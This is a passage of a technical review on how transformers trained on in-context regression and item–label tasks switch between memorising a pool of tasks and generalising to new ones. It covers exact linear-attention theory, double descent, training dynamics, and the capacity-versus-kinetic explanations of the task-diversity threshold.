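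The threshold's growth with dimension is much harder for coverage to explain. Between d = 8 and d = 32, the coverage estimate for δ = 0.25 rises by a factor of 2⁴⁸, or nearly 300 trillion, while the measured threshold rose about fourfold. To match all three measurements, δ would have to increase with dimension, from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.7. At δ = 0.7, the nearest stored vector would leave about half of the signal unexplained. Yet ridge regression was about equally accurate at every dimension, and with 2²⁰ tasks the transformers stayed close to it.

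Lu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the memorising predictor by a more general argument. The predictor is a kernel smoother, a method that averages stored points and gives nearby ones more weight. For such methods, the number of points needed to reach a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension d. How a threshold grows with d is therefore better evidence than its value at any one d. This test still rejects only the coverage account, because any theory in which the threshold grows in proportion to d, or to a modest power of d, would pass.

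### Guarantees that a number of tasks is enough

Some theorems instead give a number of tasks that is sufficient for a model to learn. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, studied a single layer of linear attention, simplified so that its only trainable part was a d × d matrix. The model multiplies Xᵀy/L by this matrix to estimate the task vector, which amounts to one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. They trained the model on M sequences, each from a new task and each used for a single weight update.

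They bounded the model's excess error on new tasks, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible matrix. One part of the bound reflects the starting weights and shrinks quickly during training. The other comes from having finitely many tasks and is proportional to

D log M / M,

where D is an effective dimension. In the worst case D = d², the number of entries in the matrix, so the excess error falls roughly as d²/M. It can be much smaller when the inputs vary mainly in a few directions. If they vary equally in s directions and not at all in the rest, s² replaces d². If the variance halves from each direction to the next, the bound doesn't depend on d at all.

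Wu and colleagues present this as theoretical support for the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, but the theory uses each task once, while the experiments reuse a pool of tasks. When each task appears once, the number of tasks equals the number of sequences, and the training data are independent samples from the wide distribution. The expected training loss then favours the generalising solution, so it is not puzzling that the model generalises, as it is with a reused pool. The factor d² may also reflect the number of sequences needed to fit the matrix, not the number of distinct tasks. In the calculation by Lu and colleagues, which allows tasks to recur, the number of sequences scales with d² but the number of tasks only with d.

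An upper bound of this kind also doesn't show that a model fails with fewer tasks, which a threshold would require. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove that polynomially many pretraining and prompt examples are enough under certain conditions. Their test tasks all belong to the pretraining mixture, so the result is about recognising a known task and doesn't give the number of pretraining tasks needed for new ones. Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*, do cover new tasks. They prove that for nonlinear functions of w·x, with every w in the same r-dimensional subspace, a number of pretraining tasks polynomial in d is enough, and the required prompt length depends on r, not d.

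## A threshold equal to the dimension: the exact theory of linear attention

Lu and colleagues calculated the error of one simplified model exactly, both on the pool's tasks and on new ones, so their result shows when a pool is too small as well as when it is large enough. With long prompts and plenty of training data, the model solves new tasks if the number of tasks in the pool, M, is at least the dimension of a task vector, d. With a smaller pool, it misses part of almost every new task.

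At d = 8, a threshold equal to the dimension would be 8 tasks, but Raventós and colleagues measured a threshold of about 16,000 in a transformer. Going through the calculation step by step shows why the two differ.

### From attention to a single matrix

In ordinary attention, the model scores each position in the prompt by a dot product, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the scores themselves as weights. Lu and colleagues solved a model with a single layer of linear attention and no MLP.

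Each example enters the layer as one vector zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) with d + 1 entries. The last input enters as z = (x, 0), with a zero in place of the missing answer. The prediction is then

prediction = (1/L) Σᵢ (v·zᵢ)(zᵢᵀBz),

where the vector v and the matrix B hold the trainable weights. Since the inputs and tasks have no preferred direction, Lu and colleagues expect the best v to use only the answer yᵢ and ignore xᵢ, and they fix it that way. The formula then simplifies to

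prediction = xᵀ(Γs + gc), with s = (d/L) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ and c = (1/L) Σᵢ yᵢ².

The d × d matrix Γ and the vector g contain all the remaining weights. A prompt of any length affects the prediction only through the vector s and the number c. In the limit that Lu and colleagues take, the term with c does not affect the errors, so the prediction can be taken as xᵀΓs.

The vector s is a rough estimate of the task vector w. Lu and colleagues give each coordinate of x a variance of 1/d, so that w·x has a variance of about 1, and always predicting zero gives an error of 1 + σ². Substituting y = w·x + ε into the definition of s gives w plus a random error, whose variance in each coordinate is about

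q = (1 + σ²)d/L.

In a very long prompt, q is close to zero and s is almost equal to w. Setting Γ to the identity matrix then gives the right answer for any task. In a shorter prompt, the best Γ shrinks s towards zero to allow for the error.

### Training as a regression problem

The prediction is the sum of Γⱼₖxⱼsₖ over all j and k. Each product xⱼsₖ is a known number for a given prompt, and the Γⱼₖ are unknown coefficients. Training the layer is therefore a linear regression with about d² coefficients, in which each training sequence supplies one data point. Lu and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, which makes it a ridge regression. It fits the model's weights to all the training sequences, unlike the ridge regression introduced earlier, which estimates a task from the examples in a single prompt.

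Ridge regression has a unique solution with an explicit formula, so there is no need to simulate the training. The solution still depends on the particular pool, inputs and noise. Lu and colleagues remove this dependence by taking the proportional limit, with L/d, M/d and n/d² fixed. Their calculation uses random matrix theory and includes some heuristic steps, so they check the results against simulations.

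### Why the behaviour changes at M = d

The reason for the threshold is easiest to see with very long prompts and unlimited training sequences. Then s equals w, and the training error is smallest when Γwₘ = wₘ for every task in the pool. Because Γ is a matrix, it then also leaves every weighted sum of those tasks unchanged.

If M is less than d, these weighted sums cover only M of the d directions in the task space. No training prompt produces an s with a component in the other d − M directions, so the data don't determine Γ's values there. Even a tiny penalty on the weights then sets those values to zero. The trained Γ keeps the part of a new task that lies in the directions covered by the pool and removes the rest. For example, with d = 2 and the single pool task (1, 0), the model treats the new task (0.6, 0.8) as (0.6, 0).

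On average, a fraction M/d of a random vector's squared length lies in the covered directions. The error on new tasks is therefore

σ² + (1 − M/d) if M < d, and σ² if M ≥ d,

while the error on the pool's tasks is σ² at every pool size. With d = 100, a pool of 50 tasks loses half of the signal in a new task and a pool of 99 loses a hundredth. Any 100 random vectors cover all the directions, so with 100 tasks the loss is zero. Γ has as many entries as d task vectors contain numbers, so M = d could look like a limit on storage, but nothing in this derivation depends on running out of room.

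Below the threshold, the model has learned which directions the pool covers but has not stored the individual vectors. It can therefore solve some new tasks, such as the sum of two pool tasks. The memorising predictor would answer such a task with a mixture of stored vectors instead. "Memorising" means something weaker here than for the transformers of Raventós and colleagues.

With a limited number of sequences, the model needs a margin above d. If n is larger than d² and the prompts are long, the formula of Lu and colleagues for M > d becomes

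error on new tasks = σ² + σ²(M/d) / [(n/d² − 1)(M/d − 1)].

With n = 2d² and σ² = 0.01, this gives 0.12 for M = 1.1d, 0.03 for M = 2d and 0.021 for M = 10d. A pool only slightly larger than d covers some directions very thinly, so noise in the training answers strongly affects the weights in those directions.

### Shorter prompts remove the sharp boundary

With prompts of ordinary length, s contains errors, and the trained matrix has to allow for them. When n is much larger than d², it approaches

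Γ = R(R + qI)⁻¹, with R = (1/M) Σₘ wₘwₘᵀ.

The matrix R describes how much the pool's tasks vary in each direction. In a direction where their variance is r, Γ multiplies the estimate by r/(r + q). This factor is zero in directions the pool doesn't cover. Where r is close to 1, the factor is close to 1/(1 + q), the best value for the wide distribution. As M passes d, the smallest variances rise gradually from zero. At M = 2d, the variances still range from about 0.09 to 2.9, so Γ is not yet close to the best matrix for new tasks.

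The table shows the error these formulas give beyond the noise, as a fraction of the signal. It assumes unlimited training sequences and uses the same prompt length and noise level as Raventós and colleagues, L = 2d and a noise variance 1/32 of the signal's. The formulas are exact only for large d, so the task counts for d = 8 are approximate.

| Pool size | Tasks at d = 8 | Error on new tasks | Error on pool tasks |
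|---|---|---|---|
| M = d/2 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| M = d | 8 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| M = 2d | 16 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| M = 10d | 80 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | – | 0.34 | 0.34 |

As M increases, the error on new tasks falls steadily and the error on pool tasks rises, with no abrupt change at M = d. By M = 10d the two errors are almost equal.

Even with unlimited pretraining tasks, linear attention misses about a third of the signal, while ridge regression within the prompt misses only about 3% under the same conditions. Ridge regression adjusts to the particular inputs in each prompt, whereas linear attention applies the same Γ to every prompt. Above its threshold, linear attention therefore generalises in that it treats new and old tasks alike, but with 16 examples in eight dimensions it is far less accurate than the transformers that matched ridge regression.

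### More data or longer prompts can make the error worse

The error does not always fall as the number of training sequences grows. With unlimited tasks, long prompts and almost no penalty on the weights, the error on new tasks is

1 − n/d² + σ²/(1 − n/d²) if n < d², and σ²(n/d²)/(n/d² − 1) if n > d².

For σ² = 0.01, it falls to 0.20 at n = 0.9d², climbs without bound as n approaches d², and then falls again, to 0.11 at 1.1d² and 0.02 at 2d². Statisticians call this pattern double descent. Near n = d² there are about as many data points as weights, so the model can still fit every training answer exactly, noise included, but only with extremely large weights. A stronger penalty lowers the peak.

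Lu and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with d = 100, for both new tasks and pool tasks. They do not expect double descent to carry over to training on mostly new data, which is usual for large language models.

Longer prompts can also increase the error. In the earlier example with half as many tasks as dimensions and almost no penalty, the error on new tasks falls from 1.23 at L = d to about 0.89 near L = 12d, then rises to 1.27 at L = 100d. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.01. The error on pool tasks can also be lowest at a finite prompt length, depending on the pool size and the noise.

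Short prompts do badly because s is a poor estimate of w. Long prompts also do harm, because they remove a limit on the size of the weights. In the formula for the trained matrix, q appears exactly where a penalty on the weights would, so the random errors in s keep the weights smaller even when there is no explicit penalty. As the prompts lengthen, these errors shrink and so does this effect. During training, s then has only tiny components in the directions that the pool doesn't cover, and the model fits noise in the answers by putting very large weights on them. A new task has a full-sized component in those directions, which the large weights magnify.

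This failure occurs only when the pool is too small and the penalty is negligible. Lu and colleagues note that increasing the penalty with prompt length could remove the failure, but they leave open whether doing so is justified in practice or in theory.

### Tests on linear attention and full transformers

To locate the transition, Lu and colleagues subtracted the error on pool tasks from the error on new tasks. They computed this gap for linear attention with d between 100 and 140 and for the memorising predictor with d = 100. The two gaps were similar for small pools, but the gap for linear attention fell sharply once M passed about d, in agreement with the theory.

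When the pool is large, doubling it halves the gap for linear attention. With very long prompts, the gap for the memorising predictor shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/(d−1)), so at d = 100, halving it would take a pool about 800 trillion times as large.

Lu and colleagues then trained more realistic networks with d = 20, 40 and 80. One used linear attention with all its weights trainable, one used softmax attention alone, and others combined two or three layers of softmax attention with MLPs. Unlike Raventós and colleagues, they trained on a fixed set of sequences, typically for about 10,000 passes.

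All the networks showed double descent. The theory predicts that the peak occurs at a number of sequences proportional to d², so the fitted exponent should be 2. It was close to 2 for full linear attention (1.87) and for the networks with two and three layers and MLPs (2.13 and 2.08), but further off for softmax attention alone (1.66).

The test of task diversity used the two-layer network with MLPs, prompts of d examples and 10d² training sequences. When plotted against M/d, the gaps for the three dimensions were close together and dropped near M/d = 1. They approached zero slightly below that value. Lu and colleagues take this as a hint that this network needs fewer tasks than linear attention does.

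This supports a threshold that grows in proportion to d, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, because the prompt length, the amount of data and the width of the network also grew with d. The gap is also an incomplete measure of generalisation, because it is zero for a model that does equally badly on new and old tasks. Linear attention with unlimited tasks and short prompts comes close to this, as the last row of the table shows.

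The amount of data may explain why these transformers began to generalise at about one task per dimension, and those of Raventós and colleagues at about 2,000 tasks per dimension. At M = d, the 10d² sequences come to 200 to 800 per task. Raventós and colleagues trained a larger network on about 7,800 sequences per task near their threshold, without repeating any. A transformer that generalises after a few hundred sequences per task might have memorised the pool if trained on more.

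### Eight tasks or sixteen thousand

Linear attention cannot make that switch, because it can't represent the memorising predictor. In the earlier example with d = 1, the pool was {−1, +1}, the five examples averaged 0.3, and the memorising predictor returned almost exactly 1. Linear attention's estimate must be proportional to the average answer, since the term with c doesn't help when positive and negative tasks are equally likely. The best factor for this pool is 1/(1 + 0.25/5), or 0.952, which gives an estimate of 0.286.

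That is the same answer ridge regression gives, even though the model has trained only on the tasks −1 and +1. The best weights depend on the pool's variance, which is 1 here, as in the wide distribution, and not on the pool having only two values. To use the fact that there are only two, a model would need something like the memorising predictor's exponential weights, which rise steeply for the stored vector that fits best.

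More training data therefore moves the weights towards R(R + qI)⁻¹, and they stay there, which is why linear attention never shows transience.

So M = d is a permanence threshold, while the value of about 2¹⁴ tasks that Raventós and colleagues measured at d = 8 is a reversal threshold.

At d = 8, their transformer matched the memorising predictor up to a departure threshold of about 2⁶ tasks, although 8 random tasks already cover all eight directions. Covering the task space is thus enough for linear attention but not for that transformer, which could lower its training error further by identifying individual tasks. Linear attention has no departure threshold, because it already fails to match the memorising predictor with the two-task pool above.

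The theory establishes that a trained model can generalise from a number of tasks proportional to d. But linear attention can't memorise the tasks, so the theory can't explain why a transformer that could memorise them generalises instead.

### Nonlinear tasks

Two papers from October 2026 replace the linear task with a single-index task, y = f(w·x) + ε, where f is a fixed nonlinear function and the task vector w still varies from prompt to prompt. In *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the model unchanged and found that it learns only the linear part of f, while the rest acts as extra noise.

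For example, if f is a sine and w·x has variance 1, about 85% of the variance of f(w·x) is linear in this sense. The other 15% remains in the error no matter how many tasks, examples or sequences the model receives. When the tasks vary equally in every direction, the transition is still at M = d, but above it the error approaches this higher floor. More generally, the transition is at the number of directions in which the tasks vary at all. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies pools whose tasks vary more in some directions than in others.

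If f has no linear part, as with f(z) = z² − 1, the threshold disappears. Letey and colleagues show that the error then depends only on the noise and on n/d², not on the number of tasks or the prompt length. A more diverse pool of pretraining tasks helps only if the model can represent a solution that works for new tasks.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two ways of adding the missing nonlinearity. The kernel learner converts each input into a longer list of fixed nonlinear features and applies linear attention to the list. The feature learner applies linear attention to the original input and passes the result through a nonlinear function that it learns during training. The paper calculates the errors with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and the results agree closely with those of trained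 models.

The main experiments used d = 32 and a target function with a linear and a quadratic part. The kernel learner used 559 features, 32 linear and 527 quadratic, so its attention matrix had about 312,000 entries, compared with 1,024 for the feature learner. Each learner's double-descent peak was near the number of entries in its attention matrix.

Gu and colleagues trained both on a pool of 24 tasks with prompts of 1,024 examples. The table shows the errors, scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1.

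| Training sequences | Learner | Error on pool tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Feature | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 36,864 | Kernel | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | Feature | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel | 0.037 | 0.657 |

With enough data, the kernel learner did better than the feature learner on the pool's tasks but remained much worse on new ones. According to the theory, even with unlimited data, the errors on new tasks would settle at about 0.36 for the feature learner and 0.67 for the kernel learner.

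The argument about covered directions helps explain the difference. For the feature learner, 24 tasks cover three-quarters of the 32 directions. The kernel learner represents each task as a vector of 559 numbers, so 24 tasks cover only about 4% of its directions, and covering them all would take 559 tasks. The kernel learner does better than expected from 4% coverage, partly because its 32 linear features account for three-quarters of the target's variance.

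When Gu and colleagues varied M/d, the kernel learner outperformed the feature learner on pool tasks only when the pool was small and data was plentiful. On new tasks, it did better only when training sequences were scarce, in a range where the feature learner was near its double-descent peak. To recover a quadratic part of the target, the kernel learner needs on the order of d² examples in the prompt, while the feature learner needs only on the order of d.

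The threshold is therefore proportional to the dimension of the representation to which the model applies attention, and this dimension may be far larger than the input's. This makes M = d harder to apply to a full transformer, whose MLPs change the representation from layer to layer.

### How the weights change during training

The theory of Lu and colleagues describes the weights only after training. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, tracked them from the start of training in nearly the same model, but without noise in the answers. Because the loss is quadratic in the weights, the equations of gradient descent can be solved exactly. Certain combinations of weights each approach their final value exponentially, at a rate that depends on how strongly the training data constrain that combination. With fewer training sequences than weights, the data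 leave some combinations unconstrained.

They compared training sets of 10 and 100 prompts, with d = 10, 100 examples per prompt and a small penalty on the weights. The training error fell quickly in both cases. With 10 prompts, it came close to zero while the error on new tasks rose. With 100 prompts, the error on new tasks fell throughout training.

Each prompt in Bai and Huang's experiment has its own task, so the number of tasks always equals the number of training sequences. They describe the result as a change from memorising to generalising as task diversity increases, but the experiment can't separate the effect of more tasks from that of more sequences. Ten tasks would be enough to cover ten directions, but ten sequences are far too few to determine the model's 110 weights. The failure with 10 prompts is therefore better understood as ordinary overfitting to those prompts, and it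 is weak evidence about how many distinct tasks a model needs when it has plenty of data for each.

Bai and Huang's experiments without a penalty support this reading. In a version of the model with exactly d² weights, the model began to generalise only after the number of prompts had passed d². The boundary was gradual at such small dimensions, and they located it with a rough criterion, a test error about six times the training error.

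The requirement of d² sequences also depends on how the model is trained. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analysed a similar linear-attention model that receives a fresh batch of prompts at every step instead of fully fitting a fixed set. They found that training succeeds with order d prompts in total, rather than d², each with order d examples. Every prompt again has its own task, so the number of tasks is still of order d.

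## Limited storage or slow memorising: two hypotheses and a test

Since a full transformer can represent the memorising predictor, a theory of its threshold has to explain why training doesn't produce that predictor. In both of the main explanations, memorising gets harder as the pool of tasks grows, but for different reasons. The capacity hypothesis is that the network runs out of room for the tasks. The kinetic hypothesis is that it has enough room, but storing the tasks takes so long that it learns to generalise first.

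### What each hypothesis assumes and predicts

The memorising predictor has the lowest training loss, but the capacity hypothesis assumes that a network with a fixed number of weights can store only a limited number of tasks. If the pool contains more tasks than that, a network that memorises gets some of them wrong, and its loss can rise above that of the generalising predictor, which needs the same capacity whatever the size of the pool. When it does, training leads to the generalising predictor because it is the best solution the network can represent.

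The kinetic hypothesis assumes that one part of the network memorises the tasks and another learns the general rule, and that both start learning when training begins. Training changes the weights in response to the remaining error, so the part that succeeds first leaves the other with little error to learn from. The hypothesis also assumes that memorising takes longer with more tasks, while learning the general rule takes about the same time for any large pool. The threshold is the pool size at which the two times are equal.

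The capacity hypothesis predicts a permanence threshold because it is about the best solution available to the network, while the kinetic hypothesis predicts an onset threshold because it is about which solution forms first. Both could be true of the same network, at different pool sizes.

| Change | Capacity hypothesis | Kinetic hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| More storage, same learning speeds | Threshold rises | No change |
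| Longer training | No change, if training was already long enough | No change in which solution forms first, but memorising may follow later |
| Slower generalising | No change | Threshold rises |
| Faster memorising | No change | Threshold rises |

Changing the size of the network affects speed as well as storage, so it doesn't test the two separately. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured both in small transformers that learned division modulo a prime number. They were studying grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it gets unseen examples right. For each network size, they timed how long the network took to generalise and how long it took to memorise random labels with the same information content as the training set.

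The time to memorise depended mainly on the fraction f of the network's capacity that the data filled. For fractions between 2% and 51%, it grew roughly as e^(11.1f). If a dataset fills half of one network's capacity and a quarter of another's, the larger network memorises it about 16 times faster. A higher threshold in a larger network is therefore compatible with both hypotheses. Raventós and colleagues found that widening their small model raised the threshold but widening their base model did not, and this result doesn't show which hypothesis is right.

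Song and Ye also found that some networks generalised immediately, without memorising first, even though their estimated capacity was more than enough to memorise the training set. Memorising consistently came first only in networks above a certain size. This size correlated with the size at which the two measured times were equal, but differed from it systematically. These results support the kinetic hypothesis only by analogy, because each network learned a single task and "generalising" meant solving new examples of that task.

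### Is the linear-attention threshold a capacity limit?

Gibson and colleagues present the linear-attention theory of Lu and colleagues as the capacity view and contrast it with the kinetic view. This classification is partly right. The theory describes fully trained weights, so its threshold does not depend on learning speeds. Linear attention also generalises permanently because of a limit on what it can represent.

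However, the pool determines where the threshold falls. It falls at M = d because that is the size at which the pool's tasks cover every direction.

A storage limit and the result of Letey and colleagues give different thresholds when tasks vary in only some directions. Suppose d = 100, so that the model's matrix has 10,000 entries. If tasks vary in all 100 directions, 100 numbers describe each task and the matrix would have room for 100 tasks, so both give a threshold of 100. If tasks vary in only 20 directions, 20 numbers describe each task and the matrix would have room for 500. A storage limit would therefore raise the threshold to 500, whereas the result of Letey and colleagues lowers it to 20, the number of directions in which the tasks vary.

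The linear-attention threshold is therefore not a storage limit. Testing the capacity hypothesis requires a network that can memorise the pool and a way to measure how much it can store and how quickly it memorises.

### A network that can either recall or copy

Nguyen and Reddy (ICLR 2025) ran such a test with their item–label task, in which a model can either recall the query's label (+1 or −1) from its weights or copy it from the matching item in the prompt. Each item was a vector of d = 63 numbers with length close to 1, and each prompt held L = 100 item–label pairs. Like Chan and colleagues, they measured copying on new items and recall on familiar queries with no match in the prompt.

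The transformer had a single attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP, 512 units wide. When the pool held far fewer than about 10,000 items, the trained network recalled labels but could not copy them. It copied labels instead of recalling them when the pool was far larger than that. Accuracy on new items stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped to nearly 100%.

This threshold is not comparable to the 2¹⁴ tasks that Raventós and colleagues found in regression, although the numbers look similar, because a task here is a single item with a one-bit label and a regression task is a vector of eight numbers.

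Nguyen and Reddy then built a minimal model that they could analyse mathematically. It assumes that the MLP sees only the query and does all the recalling, that attention does all the copying, and that their outputs add:

score = z_MLP + z_ATT.

The predicted probability of the label +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The model also reduces attention to two trainable numbers, β and w:

z_ATT = w Σⱼ aⱼℓⱼ, with aⱼ proportional to exp(β xⱼ·x),

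where x is the query, and xⱼ and ℓⱼ are the items and labels in the prompt. The weights aⱼ add up to one. The number β determines how strongly attention favours the matching item, and w determines how much the retrieved labels affect the answer.

The dot product xⱼ·x is about 1 for the matching item and about 0 for the others, so the matching item receives a share of the attention equal to

e^β / (e^β + L − 1).

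With L = 100, this share is 1% at β = 0, 60% at β = 5 and 99.6% at β = 10. Copying works well only when both β and w are large, and both start near zero.

Nguyen and Reddy stress that they did not derive the minimal model from the transformer. They support it by showing that it has the same sharp threshold and sudden improvement, and by testing its predictions on the transformer.

### How attention learns to copy

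While β and w are small, the average loss is approximately

loss = (loss of the MLP alone) − (c₁/L)(w e^β − c₂w²/2).

Here c₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone assigns to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2, when the MLP is guessing, and falls towards zero as the MLP memorises the pool. The number c₂ is another average over the MLP's outputs and lies between 0 and 1. Gradient descent on this loss gives

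dw/dt = (c₁/L)(e^β − c₂w),

dβ/dt = (c₁/L) w e^β,

where t is proportional to the number of training steps.

The factor 1/L makes learning slow because untrained attention is spread evenly over L items, only one of which is useful. Memorising slows it further, through the factor c₁. The MLP's learning is almost unaffected at this stage because the attention term in the loss is very small. If the MLP memorises the whole pool before attention has learned to copy, no error remains to drive further learning, and the network never acquires in-context learning.

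When w is zero, the first equation still gives it a small positive growth rate, because the labels in a prompt are often unbalanced by chance. If 55 of the 100 labels are +1, a query copied from a random item has a 55% chance of being labelled +1, so even an average that weights all the labels equally is slightly informative. Once w is positive, β grows too, and the factor e^β then speeds up the growth of both.

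An approximate solution is possible because the term c₂w is small at first. Without it, dividing the first equation by the second gives dw/dβ = 1/w. If w starts at zero and β at β₀, then w = √(2(β − β₀)). Putting this into the second equation and integrating from β₀ to infinity shows that the network acquires in-context learning at the time t for which

2∫₀ᵗ c₁ dt′ = √(2π) L e^(−β₀).

In this approximation β becomes infinite after a finite time, which corresponds to the sudden jump in accuracy. If c₁ is constant, β takes 84% of the waiting time to rise by 1. With L = 100 and β₀ = 0, the matching item still receives less than 3% of the attention at that point. This explains why accuracy can stay at chance for so long before it jumps.

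With an unlimited pool, the MLP cannot memorise, so c₁ stays at 1/2 and the left-hand side is simply t. Nguyen and Reddy call the resulting time t_ICL:

t_ICL = √(2π) L e^(−β₀), or about 2.5 L e^(−β₀).

The time needed to acquire in-context learning is therefore proportional to the context length. It also depends exponentially on the starting weights, so lowering β₀ by 0.7 doubles the time.

### The race between the two parts

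With a finite pool, the left-hand side of the condition grows more slowly as the MLP memorises. Nguyen and Reddy define

I_M(t) = 2∫₀ᵗ c₁(t′) dt′,

which works like a clock that runs at normal speed while the MLP is guessing and slows down as the MLP memorises. Attention learns to copy when the clock reaches t_ICL. The final reading, I_M(∞), can serve as a measure of how long the MLP takes to memorise M items. The network acquires in-context learning if

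t_ICL < I_M(∞).

Suppose the MLP's error falls exponentially, with c₁ = ½e^(−t/T). The clock then levels off at T. If t_ICL is 250 and T is 1,000, the network learns to copy at time 288, only slightly later than with an unlimited pool. With T = 300 it learns at time 538, and with T = 251 at time 1,387. With T = 249 it never learns. Long delays occur only when T is very close to t_ICL, so most networks learn to copy fairly early or not at all.

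The same quantity distinguishes the two hypotheses. If the MLP has too little capacity to memorise the pool, some error always remains, so c₁ never falls to zero and I_M(t) grows without limit. Attention then has unlimited time to learn, and the network eventually generalises no matter how large t_ICL is. The threshold is then the smallest pool that the MLP cannot fully memorise, which is the capacity hypothesis.

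If I_M(∞) is finite, the MLP can memorise the whole pool. The threshold M* is then the pool size at which I_M(∞) equals t_ICL, as in the kinetic hypothesis. Above M*, the network still has the capacity to memorise the pool, but it generalises because memorising would take longer than generalising.

I_M can diverge because of the data, even when the network is large enough. Nguyen and Reddy point out that some items may be much rarer than others, as words are in a language. If an item's frequency falls no faster than in inverse proportion to its rank, rare items that the MLP has not memorised account for most of the loss, and I_M keeps growing. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that skewed data can favour in-context learning.

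### Measuring how long memorising takes

There is not yet a theory of how the error c₁ falls over time in a typical MLP, so Nguyen and Reddy measured it. They trained MLPs without attention to memorise between 500 and 50,000 item–label pairs. Throughout this range, c₁ fell fast enough for I_M(∞) to be finite. The MLPs memorised pools of up to 10,000 items almost perfectly, so capacity was not the constraint at a threshold of about 10,000.

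A rough calculation also suggests that storage isn't the limit. An MLP of this size has at least about 295,000 weights, while 10,000 random labels contain only 10,000 bits. Song and Ye estimated that their transformers could store 0.785 bits per parameter. If the same were true of this MLP, it could store over 200,000 labels.

The measurements also gave a memorisation scaling law,

I_M(∞) ∝ M^0.7.

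With ten times as many items, memorising takes about five times as long. Setting I_M(∞) equal to t_ICL then gives the law for the threshold:

M*^0.7 ∝ L e^(−β₀), so M* ∝ L^1.43 e^(−1.43β₀).

Doubling the context length doubles the time attention needs. Memorising takes twice as long when the pool is 2^1.43, or about 2.7, times as large. So if the threshold is 10,000 items at L = 100, it should be about 27,000 at L = 200.

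This prediction distinguishes the hypotheses much better than a change in network size does. In the minimal model, the MLP receives only the query, so the number of other items in the prompt doesn't affect how many labels it can store. If storage set the threshold, a longer prompt would not change the threshold.

### Tests on the full transformer

Nguyen and Reddy trained the original transformer at several context lengths and many pool sizes, and located the threshold at each length. The threshold grew with context length L as L^1.41, close to the predicted L^1.43. The agreement is impressive because the prediction used an exponent measured in separately trained MLPs and was not adjusted to fit the transformer.

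They tested the predicted acquisition time by replacing the pool at every training step, so that the MLP could not memorise it. The median time to reach 95% accuracy on new items grew in proportion to the context length, in both the original transformer and a two-layer version. With about 100 or more runs at each length, they also found the predicted long tail. Most runs acquired in-context learning fairly early, but a few took far longer, because small differences in the starting weights have an exponential effect on the waiting time.

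Near the threshold, the starting weights determined whether a run generalised. Of about 250 runs with pools close to M*, some acquired in-context learning early, very few acquired it later, and the rest had not acquired it after about 450,000 steps. According to the threshold law, lowering β₀ by 0.5 roughly doubles M*, so over a range of pool sizes, networks with the same architecture can end up with different solutions. A fixed storage limit would not by itself explain the different outcomes, because every run used the same architecture.

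In another test, the researchers removed the chance imbalances that give w its first push. Every prompt contained exactly 50 labels of each kind. The attention term in the loss then becomes

−(c₁/L) w(e^β − 1),

and its slope is zero when w and β are both zero. From nearby starting points, the two numbers can both become positive, which leads to copying, or both become negative, which leads to a worse solution.

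The transformer's threshold rose greatly when the labels were balanced. Even with 31,336 items, about three times the usual threshold, many runs never acquired in-context learning, and some stopped at partial solutions. Balancing the labels does not reduce the number of items the MLP must store, so the result strongly favours an explanation based on how easily attention learns.

### Why in-context learning can fade later

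Once attention has learned to copy, the loss is approximately

c₃e^(−w),

where c₃ is an average over the MLP's outputs that starts at 1 and falls as the MLP memorises. A large w leaves little error, so memorising becomes very slow, but it does not stop. Without a penalty on the weights, w also keeps growing, and the network never loses the ability to copy. Memorising offers no advantage that could displace copying, because copying already solves the training task.

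The situation changes if training penalises large attention weights. With a penalty of λw²/2, w settles at the value for which

w e^w = c₃/λ.

For λ = 0.001, w is about 5.2 when c₃ = 1. It falls to 3.4 when c₃ = 0.1, to 1.7 when c₃ = 0.01 and to 0.6 when c₃ = 0.001. As the MLP takes over, strong attention weights no longer reduce the loss enough to offset their penalty. In-context learning fades roughly when c₃ falls to the size of λ.

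Nguyen and Reddy reproduced this fading in the transformer by penalising the attention weights more heavily than the MLP weights. A stronger penalty made the fading happen sooner, and a strong enough one kept the network from acquiring in-context learning at all. With weak penalties, some runs did not lose in-context learning before training ended. In larger models, one penalty usually applies to all the weights and may slow both copying and memorising, so its effect is harder to predict.

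The minimal model also predicts how the losses on the recall and copying tests should be related while in-context learning lasts. When a familiar query has no match in the prompt, the model attends to some other item, whose label is wrong half the time. A wrong label gives a loss of about w, so the average loss on the recall test is about w/2. The loss on the copying test is about e^(−w). The recall loss should therefore be −½ times the logarithm of the copying loss. The transformer's losses closely followed this relation in the runs where in-context learning later faded. After the fading, the same relation should hold with the two losses exchanged.

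Regularisation has the opposite role in Cagnetta and Christensen's theory, where the memorising predictor has a lower loss than the generalising one. The model eventually memorises even without a penalty on the weights, and a penalty can prevent this. The same is true of linear regression. Nguyen and Reddy's account of fading therefore applies to tasks that copying solves completely, and cannot by itself explain transience in regression.

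### How far the result extends

The exponent 0.7 was measured for one kind of MLP and one training method. Nobody has derived it, and it may not be universal. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports that in generative models, the time before memorising begins grows as the number of training examples raised to a power between 1 and 1.1. With an exponent of 1, the threshold M* would grow only in proportion to the context length.

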